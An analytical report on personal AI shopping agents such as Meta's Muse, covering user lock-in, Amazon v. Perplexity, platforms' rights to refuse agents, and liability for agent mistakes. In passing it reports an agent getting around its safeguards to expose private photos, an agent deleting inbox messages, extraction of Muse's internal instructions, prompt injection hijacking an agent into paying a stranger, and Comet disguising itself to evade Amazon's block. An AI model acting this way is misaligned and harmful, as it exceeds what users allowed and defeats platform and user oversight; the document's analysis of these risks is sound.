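According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), each user's agent has its own virtual computer in the company's cloud, with logins and information that other users' agents can't reach. It can search for a cheaper energy deal, fill in forms, pursue a refund and keep working after the user closes the app. It asks before buying something or sending an email. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate system called Sentinel checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the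 user.

Meta's Muse can connect to the user's email, calendar and shop accounts. Its British partners include Marks & Spencer, Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's and easyJet. If a shop offers no connection, Muse uses the shop's website, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). A connected shop may well respond faster, and in the Magentic Marketplace experiment agents usually accepted the first offer they received. Partners could therefore win more sales even if Meta never told Muse to prefer them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

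#### Take-up

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). ChatGPT's app took 123 days to reach 10 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*, though many people already used ChatGPT on the web when the app came out. The same article reports that ChatGPT downloads have fallen by 25% since Muse appeared.

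These numbers show strong interest but not a dominant position. People who create an account may never come back, and 10 million is less than 0.3% of Meta's daily users worldwide. According to wallstreetONLINE's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026), more than a quarter of Muse users have shopped with it, and their average order is above $200.

Muse also had less competition than it may face later. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI offered its own agent, Dots, only to customers on expensive plans, and that Apple's and Google's agents lacked many of Muse's abilities. Distrust of Meta could hold Muse back. In an Oppenheimer survey cited by Gadget Flow, 8% of Americans said they would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30% for Google.

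#### How Meta earns money from it

Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users. Muse had no advertising at launch, but Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

In October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta wasn't charging everyone from the start because "we want to establish this Muse network". He expects the network to become more valuable as more people and businesses join. Global News also reports that he plans to make money from Muse somewhat sooner than Meta usually does with new products. Meta may take a small cut of purchases, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram. wallstreetONLINE lists advertising as another possible source of income.

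If Meta took a 2% cut of purchases made through Muse, a free user would have to spend $1,000 a month to bring in as much as a $20-a-month subscriber. Meta would therefore have a strong reason to encourage purchases and, if only its partners paid the cut, to steer users towards them.

This fits the second prediction fairly well, since platforms usually build up users before charging sellers. But the plans could change, and there is no public evidence that Muse steers anyone now.

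#### What Muse remembers

Muse records what its user tells it and uses details mentioned only once. Karan Joshi, a security researcher, got it to reveal its internal instructions, which describe an hourly process that can create a page for every person in the user's life. *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, Tom's Guide's account of a WIRED report, says these pages can cover a person's history, relationship with the user and shared interests. The instructions tell Muse not to invent details. Muse may have recorded much less about most people than the instructions allow.

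Meta says its advertising systems don't receive people's conversations with Muse or data from the virtual computer. A shop that advertises on Facebook might still report a purchase made through Muse to Meta, as many shops do with ordinary purchases. By default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI, but users can turn this off. In September, Meta also planned to release a version by the end of the year in which it couldn't see the user's virtual workspace. That would bring Muse closer to being an advocate for the user on privacy, but it wouldn't stop Meta from favouring partners.

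### Lock-in through memory

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that personal agents can keep users better than chatbots can. In Asianet Newsable's *Meta Muse Could Be A Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic Than Expected*, he says that Muse is a compelling product even though its model isn't among the best. Once people have given an agent their information and made it part of their daily lives, a competitor with a somewhat better model may not win them over.

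A rough estimate of what it costs a user to leave is

C = h × (m × n × t ÷ 2 + s)

where h is the value of an hour of her time, m is the time in hours that the old agent's memory saves her on each task, n is the number of tasks a month, t is the number of months a new agent needs to catch up, and s is the time in hours it takes to reconnect her accounts. The division by two assumes that the new agent catches up at a steady rate.

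Suppose the memory saves her 3 minutes on each of 20 tasks a month, a new agent catches up steadily over six months, and reconnecting accounts takes half an hour. At €20 an hour, leaving costs her €70. If she would otherwise keep the old agent for two years, its provider can cost her up to €35 a year in worse deals before leaving is worthwhile, and she would still have to notice that the deals were worse. If she can transfer 80% of the memory's value, the cost of leaving falls to €22, or €11 a year. Leaving would then be worthwhile even over the €12 that a slightly biased agent cost her on one broadband contract.

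#### Can users export it?

Users can get their data out of Muse. In September, James (2026) described in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* how he had asked Muse to archive the files it could access and send them to his online storage. He received 6.8 GB, which appeared to include memory files, logs and much system software. Days later, ClawBeat's *Meta makes the Muse filesystem even more accessible* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, said that Meta had begun letting users download the whole file system as a compressed archive.

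This is more than one would expect from a platform company, given Kapoor and colleagues' argument. But downloading a memory is easier than using it elsewhere. Another agent has to find the useful notes among thousands of files and interpret them correctly, and the user still has to reconnect her accounts and set new permissions. The archive may also contain pages about her friends, who never agreed to let a second company have them. The EU's right to data portability covers data that people have provided themselves, so it may not cover what an agent has inferred about them.

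A transferable memory also wouldn't remove the network effects that Zuckerberg hopes for. If broadband companies gave their best discounts only to customers whose agents belonged to the Muse network, a user who moved all her data to another agent would still lose those discounts. Meta is also extending the network to other devices. Engadget's *Meta wants people to build their own Muse gadgets, too* (2026) describes open-source software for connecting home-made hardware to Muse, but the agent itself still runs on Meta's computers.

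### Muse compared with an open-source agent

Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). The table compares Muse with an open-source agent that the user runs on her own computer:

| | Muse | Open-source agent on her computer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | In Meta's cloud, with a download option | On her own disk |
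| Who else can see her data | Meta, within the limits it has promised | The company that runs the model, unless the model is also on her computer |
| Cost | Free for most users | She pays for the model or for a powerful computer |
| Who can change how it works | Meta | She can, or anyone who copies the code |
| Access to shops | Connections with partners, websites elsewhere | Mostly websites |
| Protection against mistakes | Meta maintains Sentinel | She has to set it up and keep it working |

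The open-source agent gives her more control, but that is little use if she doesn't know how to exercise it. Axios reports that the safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox works for Meta and was using OpenClaw. An ordinary user is unlikely to be better at setting limits. Khaleej Times, citing Reuters, also describes a test in which Muse got around its safeguards and exposed a person's private photos.

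Most people will probably choose the free agent that works immediately. An independent company could offer a middle option by running open-source software for its customers, charging a subscription and letting them move their agent's memory to another provider. It would have to persuade people to pay for something Meta gives away, and few of them can see how much worse the offers they get through Meta's agent might be.

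### What evidence would decide between the predictions

Market shares are easiest to track but can mislead. A company with 60% of all agent use would influence 3% of purchases if agents handled 5% of them, and 30% if agents handled half. Where the purchases come from also matters. If Meta's Muse took sales from Amazon and spread them over hundreds of small shops, Amazon would lose power and Meta would gain it. Regulators would need to know each agent's share of purchases, how much of that goes to its partners, and what fees those partners pay.

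Default settings matter because many people never change them. In October, Muse's permissions for using websites and connected apps both defaulted to the less strict option, according to Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026). It matters more whether phones and messaging apps come with one agent already selected. Researchers could randomly assign default agents to new phone owners and check which agents they use six months later. If most people keep the one they were given, the companies that control phones and messaging apps will have a large advantage over independent agent makers.

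Data portability also needs a practical test. Volunteers could use one agent for three months, export its memory and load it into another. Both agents, plus a third with no memory, would then do the same 20 tasks, and the researchers would count unnecessary questions and forgotten preferences. If the second agent did almost as well as the first, memory would be a weak form of lock-in. If it did no better than the third, the right to download the memory would do little to help people switch agents.

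The best evidence would come from what people do when an agent gets worse. If Meta raised its prices or began favouring partners, researchers could see how many users left, how long they took and whether they had already been using a second agent. Similar data on broadband would test the first prediction. To test it more fairly, researchers could give a free agent to a random group of customers and record, over two years, how often they changed provider and what they paid. Simply comparing people who use agents with people who don't would be misleading, since keen bargain hunters may be more likely to use one.

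## Whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

An agent can make it easier to leave a company only if the company lets the agent use its website. Suppose the broadband user can cancel her contract by logging in to her old company's website. May she have an agent do this for her, and may the company block the agent?

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the right in dispute narrowly. It would let an account holder choose a program to use the privileges she already has, instead of having to use them in person. She could withdraw this authority at any time, and the agent could do only what she is allowed to do herself. The right wouldn't give her the company's data or oblige the company to build a programming interface.

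Whether a company may refuse a user's agent depends on several questions. The agent's visit might break a law against computer intrusion, or it might breach terms that the user accepted. The company might also block the agent technically, whether or not the visit is lawful, and lawmakers might restrict such blocks. In the best-known dispute, between Amazon and Perplexity, an appeals court has ruled only on the computer intrusion question.

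### Amazon v. Perplexity

#### From the first demand to the lawsuit

Amazon and Perplexity were already in dispute before Perplexity released its Comet browser. In November 2024, a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network's summary of Amazon's complaint. Amazon (2025) claimed in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity had then agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until they reached terms.

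Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025 with an optional assistant that can shop. Judge Smith explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the store. The browser on the customer's own computer loads Amazon's pages.

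Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release of Comet that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. The dispute centered on how Comet identified itself. A browser sends each website a short line of text, called the user-agent string, that identifies the program. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal an active agent. Such a string would have let Amazon block the agent.

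PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. The companies still disagreed a year later about whether Perplexity had knowingly altered the string.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Reports differ on the date, but Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), published early on the 5th, says Amazon filed on Tuesday, the 4th. Law360's case page, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), gives the same date.

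The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

#### The injunction and its reversal

On 9 March 2026, the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The date of the order comes from Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

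There was some precedent for requiring permission from both the user and the platform. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have given that third party their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

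The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. Accessing a computer means entering it.
3. Only the browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but never contact Amazon.
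4. The customer is therefore the one who enters, with the assistant's help.

The court took its technical description from a brief by the digital rights group EFF and several other organisations, and found that both companies' accounts agreed with it. It also noted that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and that courts should read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to order detergent might have helped to commit a federal crime.

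The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is open to dispute. Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passes through the customer's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). The court didn't entirely rule this out and left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself.

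Responsibility for access may therefore depend on where the agent runs, a technical detail that customers never see. Comet runs on the customer's computer, whereas Muse runs in Meta's cloud and presumably contacts the shop from there. For the same errand, a court could treat the access as the customer's if Comet ran it and as Meta's if Muse did.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

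Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

#### What remains open

The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it predicts that Amazon's hacking claims will probably fail but doesn't finally decide them. It also leaves several related questions unanswered:

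| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Does a provider break the CFAA if its agent runs in the customer's own browser? | Probably not, on the evidence in this case |
| Does it break the CFAA if the agent runs on the provider's servers? | Open |
| May Amazon forbid agents in its terms of service? | The ruling leaves that power intact |
| May Amazon block agents technically? | Nothing in the ruling stops it |
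| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as tort? | Open |

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that evidence from the company's own servers contradicted.

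At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest decision, reported on 1 December, the judge trimmed the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Letting them proceed would make sense if the mobile assistant visits Amazon from Perplexity's servers, a situation the August ruling didn't cover.

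The ruling has both benefits and risks for customers. If an agent's visit to an online store counts as the customer's own, she is responsible when it breaks the store's terms, and the company can close her account. The head of product at the social network X has already threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access.

### Reasons for refusing an agent

Platforms most readily cite security when they refuse agents, and the concern has some basis. Comet had a serious prompt injection flaw in 2025, and an agent that holds a customer's login can do a lot of damage. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store login details, while Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Perplexity also faces a class action over privacy. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports the allegation, which no court has tested,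 that Comet sends the company the full address of every page a user visits, even after the user turns off access to their browsing history.

Agents also complicate fraud detection. A shop may treat very fast clicks or an unusual route through its pages as signs of a stolen account, but an agent working for the account's owner can produce both.

Agents can increase a platform's server load. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5% of a shop's visitors used such agents, its total traffic would almost double. But agents working for users are still a small part of AI traffic. By one Cloudflare estimate, programs collecting training data generated up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

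Amazon also has advertising income to protect. Its advertising revenue is close to $20 billion a quarter, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, and much of its advertising consists of sponsored products that an agent may ignore. Amazon instead emphasises that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products unrelated to their shopping history. Both concerns can be real, since the same page can help customers and earn advertising revenue.

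Finally, Amazon can argue that because it built the store, it shouldn't have to help competitors profit from it. US competition law gives this argument considerable support. In a 2004 case involving the telephone company Verizon, the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that earns a cut of each sale, as Muse may do. It fits less well when an agent works only for the customer, because that agent is more like a friend who picks up the customer's dinner.

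### Reasons for letting it in

The user's basic argument is that an agent is another way to use a service she can already access. A website normally doesn't decide which browser she uses, and she may install an ad blocker. Pattison and colleagues also compare agents to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A screen reader leaves the decisions to its user, so the comparison doesn't cover everything an agent does. But if someone finds a cancellation form very hard to use, a ban on agents may effectively prevent them from cancelling online.

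A right to send agents could also help competition. A company that can exclude other companies' agents can push customers towards its own agent. Amazon keeps Muse out of its store but offers an agent that buys from other shops' websites. This is a reason to ask for evidence to support Amazon's security concerns, though it doesn't prove that they are a pretext.

Some of the benefits go to people who aren't shopping. In the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), civil liberties organisations warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research.

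### Who would invest, and who would bear the risk?

Zhang and Xu treat the dispute as a question of who controls the use of an account. In their model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest in making delegation work. The user sets up instructions, the provider adapts its agent to the website, and the platform protects its systems. They then bargain over the resulting gains. The model divides these by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds to the gains across every order in which the three could join.

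Access rules change what each party can threaten during that bargaining. If the platform can block the agent after the provider has paid to adapt it, the platform can demand a share of the gains. Economists call this "hold-up", and a provider may never build the agent if it expects this to happen.

Suppose an agent that cancels contracts would create €180,000 of value and cost its provider €70,000 to build. It would also expose other people's data, causing €120,000 of harm, unless the provider spent €15,000 on safeguards. These numbers are invented, but they show how the three regimes in the paper differ:

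| Regime | Provider's share of the gains | Provider's costs | Harm to others | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Control: the platform may refuse any agent | €60,000 | €70,000, so it doesn't build | None | €0 |
| User Control: the user may always send an agent | €90,000 | €70,000 | €120,000 | −€10,000 |
| Certified Delegation: the platform must admit agents that meet a standard | €90,000 | €85,000 | None | €95,000 |

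Under Platform Control, the user, the provider and the platform must all agree, so each gets a third of the gains. Under User Control and Certification, the user and the provider can go ahead without the platform and split the gains between them. The provider skips the safeguards under User Control because it doesn't bear the harm, while Certification makes them a condition of access.

Zhang and Xu would require a certified agent to have the user's explicit authorisation, keep auditable records, respect limits on how many requests it makes and collect no more data than it needs. The platform could still refuse an agent that did not meet the standard.

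The example also shows how certification could go wrong. The provider keeps only €5,000, so a €6,000 certification fee would stop it from building an agent worth €95,000 to everyone combined. A large company could spread the fee over millions of users. If platforms influenced the standard, they could make it so demanding that they regained their veto.

In the model, certification is the best option only in some cases. Platform Control does better where most of the risk falls on other people, as on a social network where an agent can read the messages of its user's friends. User Control looks better where the agent creates most of the value and can do little harm, and cancelling a broadband contract is closer to this case. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate what would happen at Amazon.

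### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues reach a similar position from ethics and law, through three principles.

The delegation principle creates a strong presumption that anyone allowed to use a service may use it through an authenticated agent. One objection is that companies often forbid customers to share an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues reply that the other person would otherwise have to pay for the service, whereas an AI agent is not a potential customer.

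That reply leaves out the agent's provider, which may earn a commission or learn what people buy. Pattison and colleagues do say that collecting training data on the side would exceed the agent's authority, but it is harder to rule out a commission that way. Their argument is therefore stronger for an agent that earns nothing from the transaction. A deeper disagreement is about what the customer's access includes, since Amazon can say that its terms never gave her a right to automated shopping that she could delegate. The principle is best read as a proposal to limit what those terms may include.

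Agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Amazon's message to Muse users at least told them about the block. A site that slows agents down without telling its customers leaves them to conclude that their agent works badly. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could treat some secret blocking as deception.

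Under the third principle, a restriction must actually help with a concrete risk, no milder measure may achieve the same thing, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits. A complete ban often fails the second test:

| Platform's concern | Is it a legitimate reason? | A milder measure than a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | Yes | A token limited to certain actions |
| Fraudulent orders | Yes | Confirmation by the customer before payment |
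| Server load | Yes | A limit on requests, or a charge for heavy use |
| Lost advertising | Probably not, according to Pattison and colleagues | A fee for access by agents |
| Protecting the platform's own agent | No | None needed |

Advertising is the hardest case. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers, which are legal, but they accept that restrictions based on cost can be justified. A free news site might have no income left if all its readers sent agents. Amazon has a weaker claim to restrict agents because it also earns money when an agent buys something.

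Even a ban is sometimes proportionate. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little harm, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who check each edit. Pattison and colleagues would also let support groups and similar forums keep agents out, if they can justify it.

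### How an agent identifies itself

A website can recognise an agent in several ways, and some are much more reliable than others:

| Method | What the website learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the program claims to be | Any program can send a false one |
| Network address and behaviour | Signs of automation, such as very fast requests | Newer agents can imitate people |
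| Digital signature | Which provider's key signed the request | It doesn't show that a customer sent the agent |
| Signed delegation | Which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits | Both sides need compatible software |

A signature works because only the provider has the secret key that produces it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signed delegation described earlier also shows that the customer authorised the agent. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on pages anyone can read anonymously, the agent should prove only that somebody authorised it, not who. The broadband user's agent could then compare tariffs without revealing who she is, and identify her only when it logs in to cancel.

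A company can hold agents to account more easily when they identify themselves. It can limit how often an agent sends requests, ask the customer to confirm large orders, and trace a series of mistakes to one provider and block only that provider. Without identification, the company has difficulty telling a customer's agent from a thief using her password.

But the same label lets a company reject every agent with a single rule. Suppose 40% of shops refuse all agents that identify themselves, and those shops detect one in five agents that don't. An honest agent can then use 60% of shops, while a disguised one can use 92%. Users will find the honest agent less useful, and its provider will be tempted to follow Comet's example. A law that only required identification would help shops that want to exclude agents for commercial reasons, while one that only guaranteed access would make shops admit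 agents that nobody could trace.

### Proposals to combine access with identification

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would also give trusted agents access to large platforms. It was introduced as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June discussion draft applied to services with more than 50 million monthly US users in social media, online shopping, personal finance or AI. It would almost certainly cover Amazon, but it would not cover most broadband companies. Covered platforms would have to maintain interfaces through which users' agents could manage accounts and make transactions, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. This would go further than Zhang and Xu's right, which doesn't require a platform to build anything.

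The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act reportedly gives agents no general right of access, so a shop could still refuse an agent unless another law prevented it.

If the broadband user's old company refuses her agent, the agent should stop and tell her, because disguising itself could put her account at risk. She would then have to cancel the contract herself. A company that makes cancelling tedious has the most to gain from refusing agents, since some customers will give up and keep paying.

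## Who is responsible when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose the broadband company lets the agent in, and the agent signs the user up for 24 months instead of 12. She now has three problems. The first is attribution, or whether the order counts as her act and so whether she has a contract at all. The second is liability, or who ultimately pays for the mistake. The third is redress, or how she gets the mistake put right. The order may count as hers even if the agent's provider owes her money for it. And a good claim for €200 is worth little if she has to take a technology company to court to collect it.

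### Four versions of the same mistake

The answers below assume that the user lives in the EU. They are likely but not certain, because courts have barely dealt with AI agents that act for consumers.

| What went wrong | Whose act was it? | Who pays? | How can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction: she never said whether fees count towards her €35, and the agent accepts a €60 connection fee | Hers | She does, unless any competent agent would have asked | Withdraw from the contract within 14 days |
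| Misread term: the agent takes 24 months for 12 | Almost certainly hers | She owes the company, but may have a claim against the agent's provider | Withdraw within 14 days, or claim from the provider later |
| Hijacking: text in a customer review makes the agent pay a stranger a €200 "deposit" | Disputed | Her bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised. Otherwise she does, unless the provider was careless | Tell the bank immediately |
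| Overreach: the agent reads "24 months" correctly and accepts it for a lower price | Hers, unless the company knew her limit | She owes the company, but has a good argument against the provider, because the agent broke a limit she had stated | Withdraw within 14 days, or claim from the provider later |

The 14 days come from EU consumer law, which lets people withdraw from most online contracts without giving a reason. UK law has the same period. This is by far the best remedy for a wrong order, because the user doesn't have to prove who made the mistake, only notice it in time. She wanted the new line within ten days, so she has probably asked the company to start early, in which case she has to pay for the days she used. Four days of a €34 contract cost about €4.50.

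However, withdrawing doesn't bring back the old contract, so if the agent has already cancelled it, she may be without internet until she finds another. US law gives no general right to withdraw from online purchases, so an American user depends more on the company's policy and on the rules about who made the contract.

### Does the order bind the user?

For human representatives, the law distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the representative reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has told him. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes he may do, given what the principal has said or done. Suppose the user asks her brother to arrange broadband for at most 12 months, and tells the company only that he handles her contracts. If he signs for 24 months, he has no actual authority to do so. But the company has no reason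 to doubt him, so his apparent authority binds her to the contract, and she has to claim her loss from him.

Software doesn't fit this scheme well. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a representative. On this view, the agent's order is the user's order, like an email she sent to the wrong person. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent authorised its conduct. The difference would matter most when an agent overreaches and the user can show that she forbade what it did.

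The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, leads to much the same result for contracts. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms. The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes, such as typing 11 instead of 1 when the seller's program offers no way to correct it. But that rule covers mistakes she makes herself when dealing with the seller's software, so it probably doesn't help if her own software misreads a term.

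A 2024 UN model law on automated contracting, which countries are free to adopt, gives more weight to what the other side knew. Under it, a company can't rely on an order that the user could not reasonably have expected if the company knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would help someone whose agent ordered 50 routers for a flat, but it would rarely help someone whose agent signed a 24-month contract, because many customers want one and the company would usually have no reason to suspect a mistake.

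The signed limits described earlier could therefore protect the user legally as well as technically. If her agent logs in with her password, the company sees what looks like an ordinary order from her. But if the agent presents a signed mandate with a 12-month maximum, the company can hardly argue that it believed she had agreed to 24 months. No court seems to have tested this yet.

Companies are responsible for their own agents too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this. Under UK guidance from March 2026, a retailer is similarly responsible for an AI agent it uses on customers, even if another firm built it. So if the broadband company's sales agent promises to waive the €60 fee, the company should expect to honour the promise. Holding both sides responsible for their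 agents is harder on customers, because a company can test its sales agent on thousands of conversations before using it, while a customer usually learns about her agent's weaknesses from her own orders.

### When is a payment unauthorised?

A payment can be unauthorised even if nobody disputes a contract, and banks have to refund many unauthorised payments. The hijacked agent's €200 transfer is the clearest candidate for such a refund.

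In the US, Regulation E treats an electronic transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. When a thief uses a customer's lost bank card, she loses at most $50 if she reports the loss within two business days of noticing it. If she reports later, her share can rise to $500, and it has no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer.

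However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave her card or login, even if he exceeds his authority, until she tells the bank that he no longer has permission. For example, the bank doesn't have to refund a customer who lends someone her card to buy a sandwich and finds that he has bought a Tesla. The example comes from *AI in banking*, a blog post by the banking software company Backbase.

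It is unclear whether this exclusion covers AI agents, because an agent isn't a "person". A bank could argue that the customer gave her login to the agent's provider, which does count as a person, or that the agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself. If either argument succeeded, she would bear the loss when the agent misread something or overreached, and quite possibly when it was hijacked. She is in a stronger position if a criminal steals her login from the provider and uses it directly, since she never gave the criminal anything.

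Under EU and UK rules, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK. But she can lose the whole amount if she failed to keep her login safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. Giving an agent her password when the bank's terms forbid it could well count as deliberate. The bank has to prove such a failure, and its record that somebody used her login isn't necessarily enough.

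A customer keeps much more of her protection against unauthorised payments if she never hands over her login. European customers can start payments through licensed payment firms. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds it first and settles with the payment firm later. In November, an AI agent bought pizzas from Papa John's in a supervised test run by the FCA. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that the agent worked under a mandate from Lloyds Bank that capped each payment and monthly spending, and that it received no account security details. The FCA says Meta declined to test its AI shopper, Muse, in the same programme before launching it.

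In the UK, Section 75 separately makes credit card companies jointly responsible with the seller for purchases between £100 and £30,000, but the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether this applies to purchases through an AI platform. Even if it does, it covers only breaches and misrepresentations by the seller, so it wouldn't help if a broadband company delivered exactly the 24-month contract the agent ordered.

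### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An older agent may come under it after a substantial modification. Someone harmed by a defective agent has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

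The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the user can't use it to recover the cost of a 24-month contract or a €200 deposit. If her agent also deleted her family photos while clearing out old emails from the company, she could claim for those.

The directive could make the most difference in cases of hijacking. If weak protection against injected instructions makes an agent defective, the provider can't reduce its liability to the user by blaming the attacker. The provider would then be liable for photos an attacker got the agent to delete, but still not for lost money.

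The directive doesn't apply in most of the UK. The Law Commission has proposed extending the British definition of a product to software, including AI, according to a Politico report relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad. In the US, a Florida court let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed in 2025, according to Dickinson Wright, though such a ruling doesn't decide whether the product was defective.

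### How contracts shift the loss

#### Banks and their customers

Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, including actions that contradict her instructions. The same applies to the actions of anyone who obtains the login after the agent leaks it. She is responsible for the agent's misinterpretations, unintended actions and overreach "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi doesn't have to investigate whether the agent had authority. Another clause makes the bank's records of her account activity conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary".

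Citi's terms make the customer responsible in all four versions. But their exception for applicable law could change that, because the US law behind Regulation E doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it. If a transfer by a thief with a leaked password is unauthorised under that law, Citi can't make it authorised by contract. The terms may still discourage customers with good claims from making them.

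These rules don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides. The bank can test and restrict its own tools, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the exemption also makes the same transfer riskier for a customer who uses a competitor's agent, so it favours Citi's products whatever its purpose.

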